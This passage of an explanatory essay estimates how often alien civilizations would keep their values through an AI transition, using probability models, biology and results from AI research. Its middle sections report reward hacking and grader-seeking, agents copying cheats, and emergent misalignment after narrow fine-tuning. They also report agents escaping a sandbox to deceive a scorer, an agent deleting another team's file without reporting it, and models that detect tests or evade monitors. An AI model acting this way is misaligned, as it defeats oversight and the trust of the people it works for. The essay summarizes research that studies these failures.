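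Humanity's success would raise the estimate by 33 percentage points, while its failure would lower it by only 14, because failure is the more likely outcome in the model. Weighted by their probabilities, the two updated estimates must average to the original 45%.

The table below changes one input, humanity's chance when the problem is middling, and leaves everything else alone.

| Humanity's chance if the problem is middling | Humanity's overall chance | Base rate now | Base rate if humanity fails | Base rate if humanity succeeds |
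|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 45% | 32% | 87% |
| 20% | 30% | 45% | 31% | 78% |
| 50% (typical) | 45% | 45% | 25% | 69% |
| 80% | 60% | 45% | 16% | 64% |

Humanity's overall chance nearly triples from top to bottom, but the base rate now stays the same because humanity is only one species among many. Humanity's chance does affect how much we would learn from its result. If one of the best students in a class fails an exam, the exam was probably hard, but a failure by the worst student is much weaker evidence of that. So people who think humans are unusually bad at preserving their values through the transition to AI should not become much more pessimistic about aliens if humanity fails, but should become much more optimistic about them if it succeeds.

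The base rate depends mostly on how often other species succeed when the problem is of middling difficulty, a case that contributes 25 of the 45 points. If they succeeded there 80% of the time instead of 50%, the base rate would be 60%. Raising their success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 10% would add only about two points. No survey about humanity measures how competent other species are.

The difficulty probabilities also matter a lot, and the ones used here are much more pessimistic than most survey answers. A more optimistic person might say 80% easy, 15% middling and 5% hard. Humanity's chance is then 79% and the base rate 84%, so the human figure can be applied to other species almost unchanged. A human failure would greatly surprise this person and cut their base rate to 47%.

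### Why the base rate may be close to zero or one

The model's 45% is an average over three possibilities. With a great many species, the share that succeeds will be close to 95%, 50% or 2%, depending on how hard the problem is. The 50% case is possible only because species differ enough in capability that about half would solve a moderately hard problem. If they were all about equally capable, nearly all would succeed or nearly all would fail, and an estimate of 45% would mean roughly what it means for Bo, who cannot tell which of two extremes is true.

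The same thing happens when difficulty varies smoothly. Suppose each species has a level of skill drawn from a bell curve with spread s, and succeeds if its skill exceeds the difficulty D. Our uncertainty about D is another bell curve, with the same center and spread u. The base rate is then

q = Φ(−D / s)

where D is measured from that shared center and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Before we learn anything about D, the expected base rate is 50% whatever the spreads are. The chance that the true base rate is extreme, however, depends heavily on how u compares with s.

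| Uncertainty about the common difficulty (u), compared with differences between species (s) | Chance that the base rate is below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|
| One third as large | About 0.01% |
| Equal | 20% |
| Three times as large | 67% |
| Ten times as large | 90% |

There is some reason to think u is large, because experts who have studied the same technology put humanity's risk of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to near certainty, and much of that disagreement seems to be about how hard AI is to control. We know much less about s. If intelligence evolves in similar ways everywhere, and species tend to build AI soon after they can, differences in skill could be small. Hive minds, thousand-year lifespans and planets with a single government would all make those differences larger.

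The three-level model puts the chance that ten randomly chosen species all fail at about one in four, which is also between Ann's and Bo's figures. If each species independently faced a 55% risk, the chance would be one in 370. Soares doubts that civilizations like ours could insure one another, because with this kind of correlation the partners might all need rescuing at once.

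## Evidence from AI systems built on Earth

Humanity's AI systems are the only ones anyone can experiment on, and what can be learned from them about other species depends on why they misbehave. Some misbehavior may come from optimization itself, the process of adjusting a system until it scores well, which every species that trains AI would face. Some may come from training on the makers' recorded culture, and a species with different records would get different results. The rest may depend on how careful the developer was. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one while holding the others fixed, and a few from 2025 and 2026 come close to doing that.

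### Learning to please the grader

Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Many then go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which an automatic grader scores their attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that recognizes the grader's tests and returns the expected answers.

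Failures of this kind do not require a language model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Human writing played no part in either failure, so there is little reason to think that AI built by another species would avoid them.

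Their own experiment asked whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects the grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to pull them apart. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job. The measure of interest is

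gap = (rate of broken promises if the grader rewards completion) − (rate if the grader rewards honesty)

The team applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The gap grew from 16 points (40% − 24%) in an early snapshot to 78 points (87% − 9%) in a late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run. Its tendency to side with users over leadership, or with either over an invented European law, changed comparatively little, so the RL had not simply made the model more suggestible.

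In almost any training environment, a system can raise its score by working out what the grader will reward. A system that does this well scores the same as one that shares its developers' aims, so training can't favor the second. This reasoning would apply to AI built by alien civilizations as much as to AI built on Earth.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of optimization, because o3 had already learned from human text before its RL began, and that text is full of exams, examiners and people who cheat. An AI that started without that text might take much longer to form the idea of a grader and might learn only cruder shortcuts, like running to the right. The tests also mostly covered coding, where RL pressure is strong and the cues about grading are clear.

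Cheating can also start without any special training and then spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. The habit carried over to a new problem with a blank record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had already seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been blank.

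Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

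The first-round cheating is consistent with the optimization explanation. The copying may come more from pretraining, since a system that has learned to continue records will tend to repeat a cheat that appears in one. Either way, a species that runs its affairs with millions of communicating AIs can't assume they will fail independently. If 1% of them go wrong on their own and others copy them, the total share that goes wrong could be much larger.

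### Narrow lessons with wide effects

A small cheat matters more if learning it changes the rest of a system's behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that this can happen with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

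*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars would suggest robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning produced the effect too, even though the grader supplies only a score, not examples of bad behavior to imitate. Other model families are also susceptible. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

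It is less clear whether ordinary reward hacking spreads in this way. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that reward hacking increased misalignment in an open RL environment, averaged over four or five training runs per setting. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the main OpenAI test counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, while the evaluations in *Shallow Beliefs* included one on disrupting a monitor, which is close to the sabotage that the OpenAI team recorded separately.

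The base rate depends on why training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior elsewhere. Nadaf sets out two explanations. In the first, the model infers from bad examples that the author it is imitating is reckless or malicious, and it imitates that author everywhere. In the second, the adjustments that optimization makes for the narrow task also happen to affect other behavior. The first requires a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of author, good and bad, while the second could happen to any species that trains networks like ours.

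Most of the evidence suggests that bad fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by strengthening something already present in it. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that is strongest on pretraining text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Nadaf extracted a similar structure from a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad fine-tuning. Blocking that structure during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the untouched model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

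Still, the model Nadaf used had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure might have come from that training and not from pretraining. Blocking the structure also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, code presented as educational led to slightly more misaligned answers than plain insecure code, the opposite of what Betley's team had found. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which is a further hint that earlier training matters.

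### What the makers' records pass on

Changing the training text and retraining a model from scratch tests the role of the makers' culture more directly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed, including stories about evil machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios, only some of which had matching synthetic documents.

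| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had only two options, so random guessing would pick the misaligned one half the time. The model trained on ordinary text did little better than that, and the rise to 51% may not mean much. The falls to 31% and 9% are stronger evidence of an effect. Part of the difference survived further training as a helpful assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. That further training did not include the kind of RL that o3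 went through, so nobody knows whether the benefit of the good examples would survive it. The good examples also did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

If such effects hold for larger systems, a species' records partly determine its outcome. Humans wrote about murderous machines for a century before building any capable ones. A species that had never imagined a rebellious machine might start in roughly the second row of the table, and one with a long literature about faithful servants might start in roughly the fourth. The latter might also be slower to check whether its AI deserved trust.

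A species with little writing could still get training data by recording its speech. Tice's models learned from about 550 billion tokens, or roughly 400 billion words. Suppose ten million reef-dwellers each speak or sing 10,000 words a day. If they recorded and transcribed everything, they would have that much text in about four days. Human books and websites are mostly written for strangers, and they dwell on crimes, wars and quarrels because those interest readers. Records of daily life would contain far more about feeding children and far fewer villains. An AI trained on them might have no toxic persona for narrow training to bring out. It would also have less practice with arguments about what to do when values conflict.

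Records can also reflect the values of people other than the AI's makers. If priests kept all the reef's records and engineers who disliked them built the AI, imitation would pass on the priests' values. The transition would then count as a failure even though the AI had faithfully learned its species' culture. Human training data may have a milder version of this problem, since the people who write the most online aren't a random sample of any population.

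Some species might train their AI by trial and error alone, without any records. Such an AI could not pick up either a villain's manner or kindness from stories. The experiments provide little evidence about this case, because every model in them started from human text. Comparing the second and fourth rows weakly suggests that good examples help more than the absence of bad ones. If so, a species with no examples to offer would be at a disadvantage.

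### How much the developer can change

Companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, yet the resulting models differ greatly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

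| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is unreliable, but they don't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Fixed differences in character between companies don't explain it either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

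Care in training may not explain the whole spread, because Gemini 4 Neon also differs from Gemini 3.8 Flash in capability, which could push the rate of cheating in either direction. A more capable agent can do more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat, but it can also find more ways to cheat.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend between capability and cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests. It concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behavior. The rates in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* fit that conclusion. Over 475 runs each, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, which is close to no change given the sample sizes.

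An even better test keeps the model fixed and changes only what people do with it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. Strict instructions that listed banned behaviors and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Training choices have large effects too. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code. In *Shallow Beliefs*, misalignment from reward hacking fell when the developers trained in environments that resist cheating. It also fell when they used inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed so that it does not learn to see itself as a cheater.

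Most of the spread in Gray Swan's results probably reflects developers' choices, though nobody has measured how much. If the same holds for superintelligence, species' outcomes will vary as much as the care they take, and the base rate is less likely to be near zero or one.

Every model in AISI's analysis attempted to cheat. Under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, eight models still got passes by cheating, and the instructions made cheating more common in four models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalizing the cheats a monitor detects can also backfire, by teaching a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. It works in small models with simple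 monitors. A well-meaning species that knew only how to penalize detected cheats might see the measured rate of cheating in its AIs fall while the real problem got worse.

### Would the same algorithm make any AI ruthless?

Some people expect all this variation to disappear as AI becomes more capable. They argue that certain learning algorithms, no matter who uses them, produce ruthless agents, meaning agents that are honest or kind only when it benefits them.

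1. A capable agent that learns from reward picks actions for their expected results.
2. Concern for others rules out some actions that would get results, so an agent will have it only if something in its design or training puts it there.
3. In today's language models that something is imitation of human text.
4. Further gains in capability will come increasingly from trial and error, which wears the imitation away.
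5. Learning algorithms are mathematics, so other species will discover the same ones and get the same agents.

If this is right, most of the difficulty is common to all species, and transitions to AI rarely preserve the makers' values unless the makers learn how to build concern into a learning agent. The o3 result roughly matches the prediction from the fourth step, since the model attended more to the grader and less to its promises as RL training continued.

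One reply is that human brains also learn from reward, yet most people are not ruthless, so at least one combination of learning algorithm and built-in drives produces a creature that cares about others. Defenders of the argument can accept this and respond that evolution supplied the drives, that nobody knows how to write them down, and that even ordinary people have often behaved badly once they held enough power. Both sides seem right. Humanity shows that such a design is possible, but not that engineers usually find it before they build superintelligence.

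The fourth step is also uncertain, because the o3 run deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a much later model, cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, so higher capability has not made visible cheating unavoidable. Alien engineers could presumably add to their training whatever a company can add to its own. Whether they would depends partly on how hard they are racing one another.

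Another reply is that laws and norms restrain even selfish people and could restrain AIs too. That may work for agents about as capable as those who enforce the rules, but it is a weak answer for superintelligence, which could find ways around its makers' rules.

The argument also assumes, though its defenders do not always say so, that makers cannot specify exactly what they want. A ruthless agent with the right goal would be a success by the standard used here. If the reef AI cared only about living children, changing songs and the link between generations, the reef-dwellers would still get what they valued, however ruthlessly it acted. Ruthlessness does damage when the goal is slightly wrong, because nothing else in the agent restrains it. A species with simple values, which are easier to specify, would therefore have much less to fear from a ruthless AI.

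### A small and uniform sample

The twenty models in the ranking all come from one species and one family of methods. They are large neural networks that learned from overlapping collections of human text, and the companies that built them read the same research. For questions about other species, they are closer to a single observation than to twenty. If another species developed its AI through simulated evolution or by copying its own brains, few of these percentages would apply. The general point about graders probably still would, as long as something scored the AI's behavior.

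The measurements are also coarse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned behavior can misbehave in entirely different ways, and proposes measuring eight kinds separately. The kind of misbehavior matters more for estimating the base rate than the overall rate does. Deleting a colleague's file to finish sooner is wrong, but it is very different from an AI having a lasting goal of its own. None of these tests measures what future an AI would bring about if nobody could stop it.

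Good results are also ambiguous, because a model that does what graders reward will do so on safety tests too. This problem will get more serious as AI improves. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized their setup as a test and sided with users because they thought the test rewarded it. We would expect a cheating rate of 0.8% from a model that shares its developers' aims, but also from one that has become very good at noticing what testers want. The reef engineers faced the same ambiguity with their nursery AI.

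The three-level model from the previous section shows roughly how far such evidence should move an estimate. In that model, the alignment problem had a 20% chance of being easy, a 50% chance of being middling and a 30% chance of being hard, for an expected base rate of 45%. Suppose the chance of seeing developers get cheating below 1% of runs is 90% if the problem is easy, 80% if it is middling and 60% if it is hard. Seeing this changes the three probabilities to 24%, 53% and 24%, and the expected base rate rises to 49%. Someone who thinks a misaligned model would pass the tests just as easily as an aligned one should not change their estimate.

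## Evidence from biology about how alien makers might differ

The base rate in the three-level model depended mostly on how competent other species are, which neither surveys of humans nor experiments on human-built AI can measure. Biology offers some indirect evidence, because it bears on what kinds of minds evolution produces and how much those minds vary. A trait gives other species better odds than ours only if it helps with the transition and many of them have more of it than we do.

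### Smarter makers and the threshold argument

Soares hopes that a fair number of species are smarter than humans by the time they reach our level of technology. Their intelligence would help them align an AI, but also build one. In the earlier example, humans needed ten years to make an AI safe and had only three. A species that does everything twice as fast needs five years, but its rivals are also twice as fast, so it has only a year and a half and is no better off.

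Greater intelligence improves the odds only if it speeds up safety work more than the rest of AI development. It might, because foresight matters more when trial and error is unavailable. Developers can make a system more capable by trying things and keeping whatever works, but the reef engineers would get no second try once their AI ran the reefs.

The main reason to doubt that makers will be much smarter than us is that evolution raises intelligence slowly, while technology grows quickly once it has started. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". We filled that niche because we got there first. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, most makers would have close to the minimum intelligence needed to start such a civilization, as assumed in the discussion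 of Conitzer's ants.

The 2012 essay *How minimal is our intelligence?* credits the writer Gwern with a related argument, that a species that found the problems of civilization easy could probably have started its civilization earlier, when it was less clever and found them hard.

The argument weakens if the gap between first technology and AI is long enough for evolution to matter. Ancient DNA gives a rough idea of how long that is. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. A genetic score that today predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years. Suppose a species needs a rise of three standard deviations, which would put its average member where about one in 740 stood before. At the same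 pace that takes

3 / 0.74 × 10,000 ≈ 41,000 years

Humans went from the first farms to AI in about 12,000 years. The gap would therefore have to be more than three times as long as ours, and probably longer. Such a score captures only some of what makes people differ, so a rise of three standard deviations in the score need not mean an equal rise in ability. Akbari and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how the score relates to what helped people survive in societies without writing. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and selection in Iceland has lowered a related score, for years of schooling, over the last century, so a species with more time to evolve will not reliably become smarter.

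The speed of evolution also depends on the length of a generation. The team assumed 29 years per generation, so 41,000 years is about 1,400 generations. A species that breeds at the age of two would need only 2,800 years to go through that many, and one that breeds at 500 would need 700,000. Deliberate enhancement could be much faster than either, so makers who master genetics long before computing are another likely exception to the threshold argument.

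There is also a dispute about whether the argument is right even for humans. *How minimal is our intelligence?* contends that climate, crops and diet determined when civilization began on Earth. At least ten separate groups took up farming within a few thousand years of each other, after the last ice age, and it seems unlikely that they all became clever enough at the same time. People had lived in the Fertile Crescent for at least 40,000 years before anyone farmed there. Perhaps humans had long been clever enough to farm, but the climate had not allowed it.

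Defenders of the threshold argument reply that the cold period lasted only about 100,000 years, while most of the evolution from ape to human happened over much longer periods. Any surplus of intelligence should then be small. The previous warm period, which ended about 110,000 years ago, produced no farms. (The essay explains this by diet: people had to stay near lakes and rivers until they evolved a way to make a fatty acid that growing brains need. That is possible, but it is only one candidate.)

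At the pace in the ancient DNA, 100,000 years would add more than seven standard deviations, but that pace can't have lasted. Akbari's team point out that if selection had been that strong and steady for tens of thousands of years, human populations would show far more fixed genetic differences than they do. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports stagnation or a slight decline in genetic factors related to cognition before farming began. The defenders' reply therefore seems about right for humans.

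A more serious problem is that intelligence may not be the last requirement for technology that a species meets. The reef-dwellers cannot light a fire under water, so they might be cleverer than humans for ten million years before some of them settle a dry shore and learn to smelt metal. They would then start their technological history far above the minimum intelligence it requires. Dolphins are a mild example on Earth. They have no hands, but according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a bottlenose dolphin's brain is 5.3 times as large as its body size predicts, compared with 7.5 times for humans.

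Still, dolphins have not overtaken us, perhaps because a bigger brain would not help them enough to justify the energy it uses. Our brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its oxygen. A bigger brain is worth that energy mostly when there is a stock of know-how to learn, such as how to cook or make tools, and a species without fire or tools has less of it. Many clever species may therefore stall at the dolphin's level rather than surpass us. Most makers would then be about as clever as humans when they built AI, and a minority would be far cleverer because something other than intelligence had delayed their building it.

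### Coherent goals and simple values

Soares also thinks some species may be more coherent than humans. A mind is coherent to the extent that its goals don't conflict, so that all its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. People who want to be thin but also want cake, for example, have conflicting goals. An AI that learns from their choices has to work out which ones were mistakes, and it can get this wrong even if its goal is to help. If its makers were more coherent, it would have less of this to work out.

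Evolution probably does not produce many such makers. Natural selection is the only known process that creates complex living things without a designer, so alien makers almost certainly went through it. It favors whatever led ancestors to leave descendants, but it has not had to make leaving descendants an animal's single goal. Animals instead evolved hunger, fear, lust and attachment to their young, each of which worked well enough where it evolved. When the surroundings change, these drives start to conflict and misfire, as a taste for sugar does when sugar becomes plentiful. A technological species changes its surroundings much faster than selection can adapt its drives to them.

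Coherence could also do harm. Makers with one clear goal lack the mixed feelings that would give them a reason to put off a permanent change, even if they have misjudged what they would want on reflection.

A mind can rank outcomes consistently and still care about hundreds of things, so consistent values need not be simple. The reef example and Bensinger's computronium alien showed why simple values are easier to specify as a goal, but simplicity also has a drawback. Suppose a species has several values, and each has a 90% chance of getting into the AI intact, independently of the others.

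| Number of separate values | Chance that all survive | Chance that at least half survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | Over 99.9% |

If success requires preserving every value, species with simple values should do best. They should do worst if preserving only some values counts, because makers who care about one thing lose everything when it goes wrong. The last column is too optimistic, though, because values depend on each other. An AI that preserved the reef-dwellers' songs but not their children would have kept one of those two values but very little of what the reef-dwellers wanted.

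Evolved makers are unlikely to be very coherent or to have very simple values, because a species that can live in many environments and learn from its neighbors needs many drives. But this is a generalization from Earth, and Soares is unsure whether humans' complicated values were a likely outcome or an accident.

### Longer lives

Long-lived makers would lose less by waiting for AI. A 50-year-old human who hopes AI will cure aging may well die if the project takes another 30 years. For someone with 900 years left, the same delay is about 3% of the time remaining. Long-lived makers would also expect to live under the AI they build, so the risk would fall on them and not just on their grandchildren.

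This advantage may be smaller than it seems if we measure a lifetime by how much alignment work fits into it. Larger animals on Earth tend to live longer and have slower metabolisms. If a species lives ten times as long as we do because its body and brain run ten times slower, 30 extra years of research give it only three human years' worth of thought.

Long-lived makers could also have rivals. If a nation whose engineers live for a thousand years expects another nation to finish first, it has the same reason to hurry as a human nation would. Its leaders might even be harder to correct, because a chief engineer with a mistaken theory could keep the job for centuries.

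Lifespan probably varies more than intelligence does among makers. Animals on Earth live from days to centuries. A species that depends on learning needs to live long enough to learn, but nothing obvious sets an upper limit. Makers could therefore have lifespans very different from ours, though longer lives would only modestly help preserve their values unless something else kept them from racing to build AI.

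### Would a hive need to rush?

Soares's example of a better-placed species is a hive mind, which he thinks would probably find alignment easier because it wouldn't need to rush. The reasoning seems to be that much of the danger comes from haste, and that groups rush because any that pauses may lose to a rival that doesn't. A single mind has no rivals and can wait until it has solved the problem.

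That works for a species that consists of one hive, as hive species in fiction usually do. The closest thing on Earth to such a hive is a colony of social insects, but each of those species consists of many colonies. The Wilson Quarterly's review of Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson's book *Journey to the Ants* quotes the two biologists as saying that organized conflict between ant colonies of one species is "far more frequent than human war".

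Evolutionary theory explains why unity inside a hive goes along with conflict outside it. Animals give up their own reproduction for a group only if their evolutionary interests match the group's almost perfectly. A worker termite shares on average half her genes with a sibling, the same as with her own offspring, so she passes on her genes just as well by raising siblings instead. Interests match best when one pair founds the colony. Colonies with different founders lack this close kinship and compete for the same food.

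The Argentine ant comes closer than most species to a single hive. In California it forms supercolonies of up to millions of nests, whose workers don't fight each other. The largest extends about 600 miles, as Seethaler (2006) reports in *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*. Where it meets other supercolonies of the same species, the ants kill each other. The biologist Melissa Thomas estimated that fighting around one of the smaller colonies killed at least 15 million workers in six months.

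Better living conditions and repeated contact do not seem to end these wars. *When supercolonies collide* (2006), the paper behind the estimate, reports results that do not fit the idea that colonies merge when living conditions get easier. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* notes that ants are more aggressive at a shared border than when they first meet a distant colony, because earlier fights make them fight harder. If hive-dwelling makers were at all like this, the hives most worried about each other's AI projects would be neighbors with a long history of war.

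In *Supercolonies* (2010), the biologist Mark Moffett describes how fighting among Argentine ants could stop. One group, the Very Large Colony, already contains trillions of ants and is spreading around the world, and the fighting would end if it wiped out every other colony. By analogy, a hive that doesn't need to rush is one that has already eliminated its rivals. Soares's claim would be true of that hive, but many hive species could reach AI before any of their hives had eliminated the others.

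The advantage also comes from being united, so a planet of ordinary individuals under one effective government could wait just as long as a united hive. Hives would raise the base rate only if they unite their planets more often than other species do. Colonies could in principle unite a planet by coming to depend on each other so completely that they became parts of one larger organism, as single cells once did. But such mergers have happened only a handful of times in Earth's history, because they require nearly all conflict between the parts to disappear.

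A species that became a single hive would have plenty of time, but its members would all think alike. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in the AI's design, ten reviewers who think independently have a 97% chance of catching it, while ten million who all think alike still have a 30% chance. Ants face a genetic version of this tradeoff. *Genetic diversity is positively associated with fine-scale momentary abundance*, a study of an invasive species, explains that genetic similarity may help colonists cooperate but can also limit their ability to adapt.

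Human experts are far from independent either, and a hive that knew about its weakness could raise some members to disagree. Time probably matters more than variety if the hive can use it to test its assumptions one after another. Time matters less if the flaw shows up only after the AI is too powerful to stop, because then one unnoticed mistake in the first attempt is enough for the transition to fail.

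Another advantage of a united hive is that it would have no group like the southern reef-dwellers, who lost everything when the northerners' AI succeeded.

### Do successive contests make makers alike?

The 2025 series of forum posts on spacefaring civilizations, the source of the 90% guess mentioned earlier, argues that makers vary much less than people usually suppose. By makers it means whoever has the most influence over the AI a civilization builds, and it gives more weight to civilizations that end up with more resources. These makers have won a chain of contests, in many of which the winner takes nearly everything.

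| Contest between | Likely winner, according to the argument |
|---|---|
| Kinds of biochemistry | Carbon-based life that uses water |
| Planets | Those that stay habitable for billions of years |
| Species on a planet | The first with enough brainpower and culture, probably a social animal that lives on land |
| Regions | Those with large populations, good energy sources and easy trade |
| States | Those that reward science and enterprise |
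| Firms | The first to sell digital products on a huge scale |
| Individuals | The few who shape the first superintelligences, perhaps ten to ten thousand people on Earth |

Another part of the argument is that civilizations face similar problems whatever their biology. They all have to trade scarce goods, deal with members who don't contribute, and delegate work to agents whose interests differ from their own. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* supports part of this, arguing that exchanges of information drive the growth of cities and that this should hold for civilizations with quite different biochemistry.

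If the contests are as selective as the post suggests, humanity's outcome would be a good guide to other civilizations' outcomes. Such strong selection would also make Soares's hope that some species need not rush less plausible, because makers who took their time would tend to lose to faster competitors.

The post says that it leaves out the arguments against this view, and there are several. One is that a contest on each planet reduces the variety on that planet but doesn't necessarily make planets alike. Every country's chess champion is good at chess, but the champions can still differ in how honest or careful they are. To make planets alike in the traits that matter to alignment, the contests would have to select for those traits, and most of the contests in the table select for speed, numbers or wealth.

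The later contests also come from a few centuries of one planet's history, and a species that lives in hives might never have firms. The post lists China, India and Mesopotamia among the regions with early geographical advantages, yet it names Europe and America as the ones that grew at the right time. A rule that needs this sort of adjustment to fit the only known case is weak evidence about other cases.

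Researchers have long disagreed about what to conclude from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. Eye-like organs, for example, evolved at least 40 times on Earth. *SETI in vivo* (2017) recounts that the paleontologist Simon Conway Morris takes such cases to mean that evolution elsewhere would almost certainly lead to human-like beings. Stephen Jay Gould thought that the history of life, if replayed, would turn out radically different each time.

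Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, agrees with Gould about intelligence. Several groups of animals evolved larger brains, but these were not independent trials because the groups already shared about 3.5 billion years of ancestry. Heads seem to have evolved only once, in a species that lived six or seven hundred million years ago. A trend among animals with heads is therefore weak evidence about life on a planet where heads never evolved.

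Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, are more optimistic about complex life, concluding that most of the key steps toward it can happen readily once life exists. This is compatible with Lineweaver's view, because a galaxy could have many complex animals but very few that build radios.

The rarity of intelligence matters little for the base rate, though, because the rate counts only species that reached an AI transition. It matters more how much those species resemble each other when they reach it. Biologists who study convergence have mostly compared organs and brains, and they have no set of independent cases in which species decided whether to trust a machine.

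The most plausible part of the argument is the claim about delegation. Any large society has agents who might serve themselves instead of the people they work for, so most makers should know something about monitoring and distrust before they build an AI. This probably gives them a minimum level of caution, though some may be more cautious than that. Methods for watching a dishonest official may still fail against a superintelligence.

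Even a partial narrowing of the differences between species would make a very low or very high base rate more likely. In the earlier bell-curve model, if our uncertainty about the common difficulty is as large as the differences between species, there is a 20% chance that the base rate is below 10% or above 90%. If the contests cut those differences in half, that chance rises to 52%.

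## Models of competition, institutions and slower development

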